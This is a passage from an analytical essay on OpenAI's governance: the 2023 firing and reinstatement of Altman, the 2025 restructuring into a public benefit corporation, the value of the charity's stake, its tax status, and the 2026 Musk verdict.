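Toner described the firing as a matter of "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company, which was our role and responsibility". Her account supports the view that the structure worked as its designers intended, and for Friday's decision it did. Directors with no financial stake removed a chief executive they distrusted, and Microsoft had no vote despite having $13 billion at stake. But the structure gave the directors no means of withstanding the reaction, since the company's staff could leave and its computing power came from Microsoft.

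Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz think the nonprofit and its purpose "should have been the star of the show" in press coverage. They also discount the employees' letter because its signers stood to gain from the company's valuation. That is a good reason not to treat 700 signatures as settling what the mission required. But the board still risked losing those employees, who would have been just as hard to replace whether they left for money or on principle.

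Robert Weissman, president of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, reached a harsher conclusion. In his *Letter to California Attorney General on OpenAI's Nonprofit Status*, he argues that the board lost its directors "precisely for trying to exercise its core duties", which suggests that the nonprofit had become the subordinate partner. He asked the attorney general to investigate whether the for-profit company now controlled the charity and, if so, to seek the charity's dissolution, which California law allows when a charity fails to carry out its purposes. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, likewise credits Microsoft and "an irreplaceable labor force" with Altman's return.

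The change of directors is Weissman's best evidence, because a board can change its mind about a chief executive without resigning. Still, D'Angelo kept his seat, and Altman had no board seat for more than three months while WilmerHale examined his conduct. Microsoft's observer had no vote. The most important threat seems to have come from employees, and a charity with no investors can face the same kind of threat. If every surgeon at a nonprofit hospital threatened to leave, its board would be in much the same position.

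The reversal can also be defended as a proper use of the board's judgment. Altman thanked the departing directors for a solution that "best serves the mission". A charity that kept its legal rights but lost its researchers could do little to develop safe AI, and many of those researchers would have gone to Microsoft, which had no duty to the charity's purpose. Stratechery's *OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain* noted at the time that Microsoft also held a perpetual license to OpenAI's work. Rosie Campbell, a safety employee who later testified for Musk's side, said she had signed the staff letter because she feared her colleagues would go to Microsoft, where she expected less concern for safety.

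This is probably the strongest legal argument, since *Oberly* leaves such choices to the directors. But it would justify giving in to any demand backed by a credible threat of mass departure. The board could then never dismiss a chief executive who was popular enough with the staff, whatever the charity's documents provided.

The board had the power to refuse to sign the agreement of November 21 and keep legal control of a nearly empty company. But it could not run the business without the people and computers that made the company worth controlling. That weakness could also count against the charity's tax exemption, given the Fifth Circuit's concern with effective control.

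One failure doesn't show that the board could never have won. It may have lost because it lacked money, staff and computing power, or because it gave the people who controlled those resources no warning or explanation of its decision. If the directors had published their evidence, recruited a successor and spoken to Microsoft beforehand, they might have kept enough staff to carry on.

Records of what Microsoft told the directors that weekend would help to decide between these explanations. Confino describes withholding computing power as leverage Microsoft had, but does not report that Microsoft used it. The departing directors' notes might show whether they resigned because they thought it would serve the mission or because they saw no way to hold out. No one learned how many employees would have left, because Altman returned before they had to choose.

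WilmerHale's full findings might clear up some of this, but OpenAI released only a summary. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back.

Better evidence would be a later case in which the board refused something profitable that Altman or Microsoft wanted, gave reasons based on the charity's purpose, and stood by its decision. Campbell testified that the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, sees little chance of another dramatic dismissal and thinks the current directors are pressing the company harder for investor returns. According to Inside Philanthropy, all but one of them are also voting members of the company's board, so refusing would usually mean overruling a decision they had helped to make.

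## Whether the 2025 restructuring protected the charity's purpose and assets

A charity may sell its assets or reorganize its business, but it must receive fair market value for anything it gives up and spend the proceeds on the purpose for which it held the asset. In a letter to OpenAI dated December 6, 2024, and quoted by The Markup (2025), California's Department of Justice described OpenAI's assets as "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose" and asked what they were worth and how OpenAI planned to transfer them.

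A fair price is not enough if the charity drops its purpose. Chan Loui and Horwitz argue in *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* that the law permits this only in extraordinary circumstances, and that OpenAI faced none. On their reading, the charity had to go on ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits humanity, and could not take the money and give it to hospitals instead. Jones, who is less demanding, wrote in Bloomberg Law that a conversion would be much more likely to survive legal challenge if directors with a stake in the buyer stayed out of the decision and the charity used valuation experts. Those steps make the process fair, but an outsider can't tell from them whether the price was right.

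### From the December 2024 plan to the final terms

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation (PBC) "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The charity would have hired its own staff and pursued projects in areas such as health care, education and science, but it would have had no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder.

In April 2025, former OpenAI employees, law professors and others asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. Their letter, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, quoted Altman's 2017 explanation of why OpenAI was a nonprofit: "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". On May 5, OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the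 change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general.

The reversal did not preserve the profit caps. Not For Private Gain quotes OpenAI's explanation that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". This is odd, because few investors would reach their caps in a crowded market, so removing them would be worth little. The need for capital, which had led OpenAI to set up the company in 2019, is a better explanation.

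The restructuring closed on October 28, 2025. The charity received a 26 percent stake, then worth about $130 billion, in the new company. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The table draws on a comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | Final terms |
|---|---|---|---|
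| Charity's control | Managed the business through OpenAI GP LLC | A minority shareholder's rights | Appoints and can remove the PBC's directors; its safety committee can halt a release |
| Mission and profit | Mission first in every decision | Directors balance the two | Mission alone in safety and security decisions; directors balance the two elsewhere |
| Charity's financial claim | About 2 percent, according to press reports, and all profits above the caps | About $30 billion, according to press reports | 26 percent and a warrant for more shares |
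| Control of AGI | The charity's | None | None beyond its powers over safety and the PBC's board |

### What the attorneys general obtained

Delaware issued a statement that it did not object, and California's Attorney General signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the charity. Most of the conditions are the same in both documents. When the PBC's directors decide a question of safety or security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the charity and can stop the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the charity's board but may attend the company's board meetings only as an observer.

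The charity controls the company through a special class of shares, called Class N. As long as the charity holds them, the company needs the charity's written approval to change the mission, sell the business or, with limited exceptions, create other shares that can vote for directors. The company must also give the charity reasonable access to research, technology and staff without charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the charity's board decides.

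These are substantial powers, but the agreement lets the charity's board give them up by relinquishing the Class N shares. The charity must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or a cut in those shares' rights, but the attorney general has no veto and would have to go to court to stop either one.

The agreement offers less assurance about the price. California relied on OpenAI's own statement that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" for the charity. Delaware went further and hired an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to analyze the transaction, but Delaware's announcement gives no figure for what the charity surrendered. OpenAI says that independent financial advisers assisted the charity's board and that the board approved the terms unanimously, but it does not say whether Altman voted.

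### How much the above-cap claim was worth

The restructuring replaced the charity's claim to profits above the caps with about a quarter of the whole company. Whether that left the charity better off depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes.

Suppose the caps let investors and employees take $500 billion in total (OpenAI has not published the real figure). If *V* is everything the business ever pays out, the nonprofit's old claim was worth *V* minus $500 billion, or nothing if *V* was less than that. Its new stake is worth 0.26*V*.

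| Total paid out (*V*) | Old claim above the caps | New 26 percent stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $676 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

These calculations leave out the charity's small capped stake, the warrant and any later dilution. They show that the restructuring left the charity better off if OpenAI becomes very successful, but worse off if it becomes one of the most profitable companies in history.

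No one knew in 2025 which would happen, so a fair price had to reflect the odds. If the only possible outcomes were $500 billion and $5 trillion, the old claim was worth more on average if the larger outcome had more than about a 4 percent chance. At 10 percent, the old claim was worth an average of $450 billion and the new stake $247 billion, a loss of about $200 billion. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz also estimates the loss at hundreds of billions of dollars. His estimate is plausible only if one believes OpenAI had a realistic chance of becoming worth trillions.

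The charity's old claim may also have been shrinking. If the caps had risen by 20 percent a year, as press reports said they would, the caps in this example would have grown from $500 billion to about $7.7 trillion after fifteen years. Even a $5 trillion business would then have been worth less than the caps, and the charity would have received nothing above them. This would be OpenAI's best answer to the charge of theft, and the company could support it by publishing the terms of the caps.

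The warrant makes up for some of the loss. It entitles the charity to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. If the company starts at about $500 billion and the number of shares doesn't change, it would have to be worth more than $5 trillion. In the example, the charity is already worse off once the company's value passes $676 billion, but the warrant would bring it nothing until the value passed $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that such a target gives the charity a reason to favor speed over caution.

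The group would be satisfied if the stake and the warrant together matched the expected value of the old claim, calculated from the projections OpenAI gave its investors. This is the right test, but outsiders can't apply it without the caps, the projections and the terms of the warrant. The final stake was, however, much larger than the $30 billion discussed in January 2025, which was between 9 and 19 percent of the company.

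### Whether the mission still comes first

The old company's operating agreement put the mission before profit. Because the charity managed that company, the attorneys general could enforce this priority through their authority over the charity's directors.

A PBC's directors must weigh the mission against shareholders' returns, even if the charity appointed them. In its May 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain pointed out that replacing directors would not solve this, because the new ones would face the same choice under the same law. Only large shareholders can sue to enforce a PBC's public benefit, and the group found no reported case of one doing so in more than a decade.

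The attorneys general dealt with this objection for safety and security, but not for other decisions. For example, the group says OpenAI's directors could weigh lost revenue when deciding whether to lobby against a law that would protect the public. The boundary is also unclear because the committee's powers depend partly on a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published.

OpenAI argues that the charity and the company have the same mission, and that the new structure lets the mission and commercial success "advance together". That may be true most of the time, but the old rule existed for the times when the two conflict. The charity could sue the PBC's directors, a remedy its critics tend to overlook, because it owns far more than the 2 percent of shares that Delaware law requires for a suit. An attorney general could press it to sue, but a lawsuit is a poor substitute for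 running the company.

### Public charity or private foundation

Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation files as a public charity. If it were a private foundation, federal tax law would require it to pay out about 5 percent of its investment assets each year. The law would also generally limit the foundation and its insiders to 20 percent of a company's voting stock. The foundation would owe a tax of 10 percent on the value of any excess, and 200 percent if it did not dispose of the excess.

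The Foundation would have great difficulty meeting either rule. Five percent of $167 billion is about $8.4 billion a year, and the Foundation granted about $41 million in 2025, though it had owned its new shares for only two months of that year. The limit on business holdings would be even harder to meet. Tax regulations normally measure voting stock by the power to elect directors, so the Class N shares that give the Foundation control would put it far over the limit.

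In its return for 2024, OpenAI claims public charity status based on public support. A charity generally qualifies if at least a third of its support over five years comes from the public, and OpenAI reports 86.75 percent, or $7.7 million of $8.9 million. But nearly all of the $7.7 million arrived in 2020 and 2023. In 2024, it received $4,433 in gifts and $686,838 in investment income. The 2023 gifts will drop out of the calculation after the return for 2027. Dividends from OpenAI would then lower the percentage further, although gains from selling shares would not. The Foundation increasingly looks like the kind of organization Congress wrote the payout and holdings rules for, one that lives off a fortune and answers to few donors.

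The New York Times report that Slashdot quotes still describes the Foundation as not private for 2025. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides that total into $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to shares, which are probably the warrant. The charity's gain is much smaller than the increase from $14.7 million a year earlier suggests, because it gave up its old claim in exchange for the shares.

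The charity also changed how it described its mission in its tax returns. In the 2023 return, it said it aimed to build AI that safely benefits humanity, without being constrained by a need to make money for investors. The 2024 return, which Altman signed three weeks after the restructuring, says the mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and leaves out both safety and financial return. Readers might have expected the mission to mention safety, since the charity had just agreed to put it first. The change has little legal effect, because the charity's purpose is set out in its certificate of incorporation and its agreement with California keeps that text. The 2024 return also mentions safe AI in its account of the year's work.

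### Control since the restructuring

The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2026) reported in January that the two boards shared all but one member. The attorneys general had given OpenAI a year to add a second director who would serve only on the charity's board. In November 2026, after the deadline, OpenAI's website still described this as a future step and listed only Kolter in that role, though the page may be out of date.

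The same page lists Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, among the charity's eleven directors. Not For Private Gain had said that appointing a new director with relevant expertise would be a sign of good faith, so his appointment counts in OpenAI's favor. He may not count as the second separate director even if he stays off the company's board, because California's agreement refers to a "current" director, which seems to mean someone already serving in October 2025.

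Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control "is illusory", because it had never imposed its values on the company. It tried to do so with the 2023 firing, but the attempt failed, which on balance supports his argument. The new structure has not yet had a comparable public test.

By July 2026 OpenAI had filed its first paperwork to go public. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy (2026) warn investors that the charity could sell its entire 26 percent stake and still choose the board through its Class N shares. Their coalition of more than 50 organizations asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to pause the offering or set conditions until OpenAI discloses such risks.

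Share sales by the Foundation worry investors but could help the charity. At the end of 2025, a decision that cut OpenAI's share price by a tenth would have cost the Foundation about $14 billion, which is a strong reason to hesitate before halting a release. Selling shares would weaken that incentive and provide money for grants.

It would also expose the directors to more pressure from shareholders, who can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. While the charity holds 26 percent, about 90 percent of the other shares would have to vote for removal. If it held 10 percent, about 74 percent of the other shares would be enough. The charity would still choose the replacements, so shareholders could disrupt its control of the board but not take control themselves.

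### What the Musk verdict left open

A jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 because he had sued too late. It did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had misused charitable assets, whether the company's growth had violated the charity's purpose, or whether the charity had received fair value for its claim on profits. A court could reach those questions on appeal only if Musk first overcame the deadline.

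Musk lost because he sued too late, but that deadline does not bind the attorneys general, who were not parties to his case. California's attorney general has ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable assets, so he still has time to challenge both the 2019 transfers and the restructuring. Aguilar and Bracy report that his office confirmed an ongoing investigation of OpenAI. Challenging the restructuring would be harder because he agreed not to object to it. But he agreed only on the condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete, and his agreement "reserves all rights and waives none".
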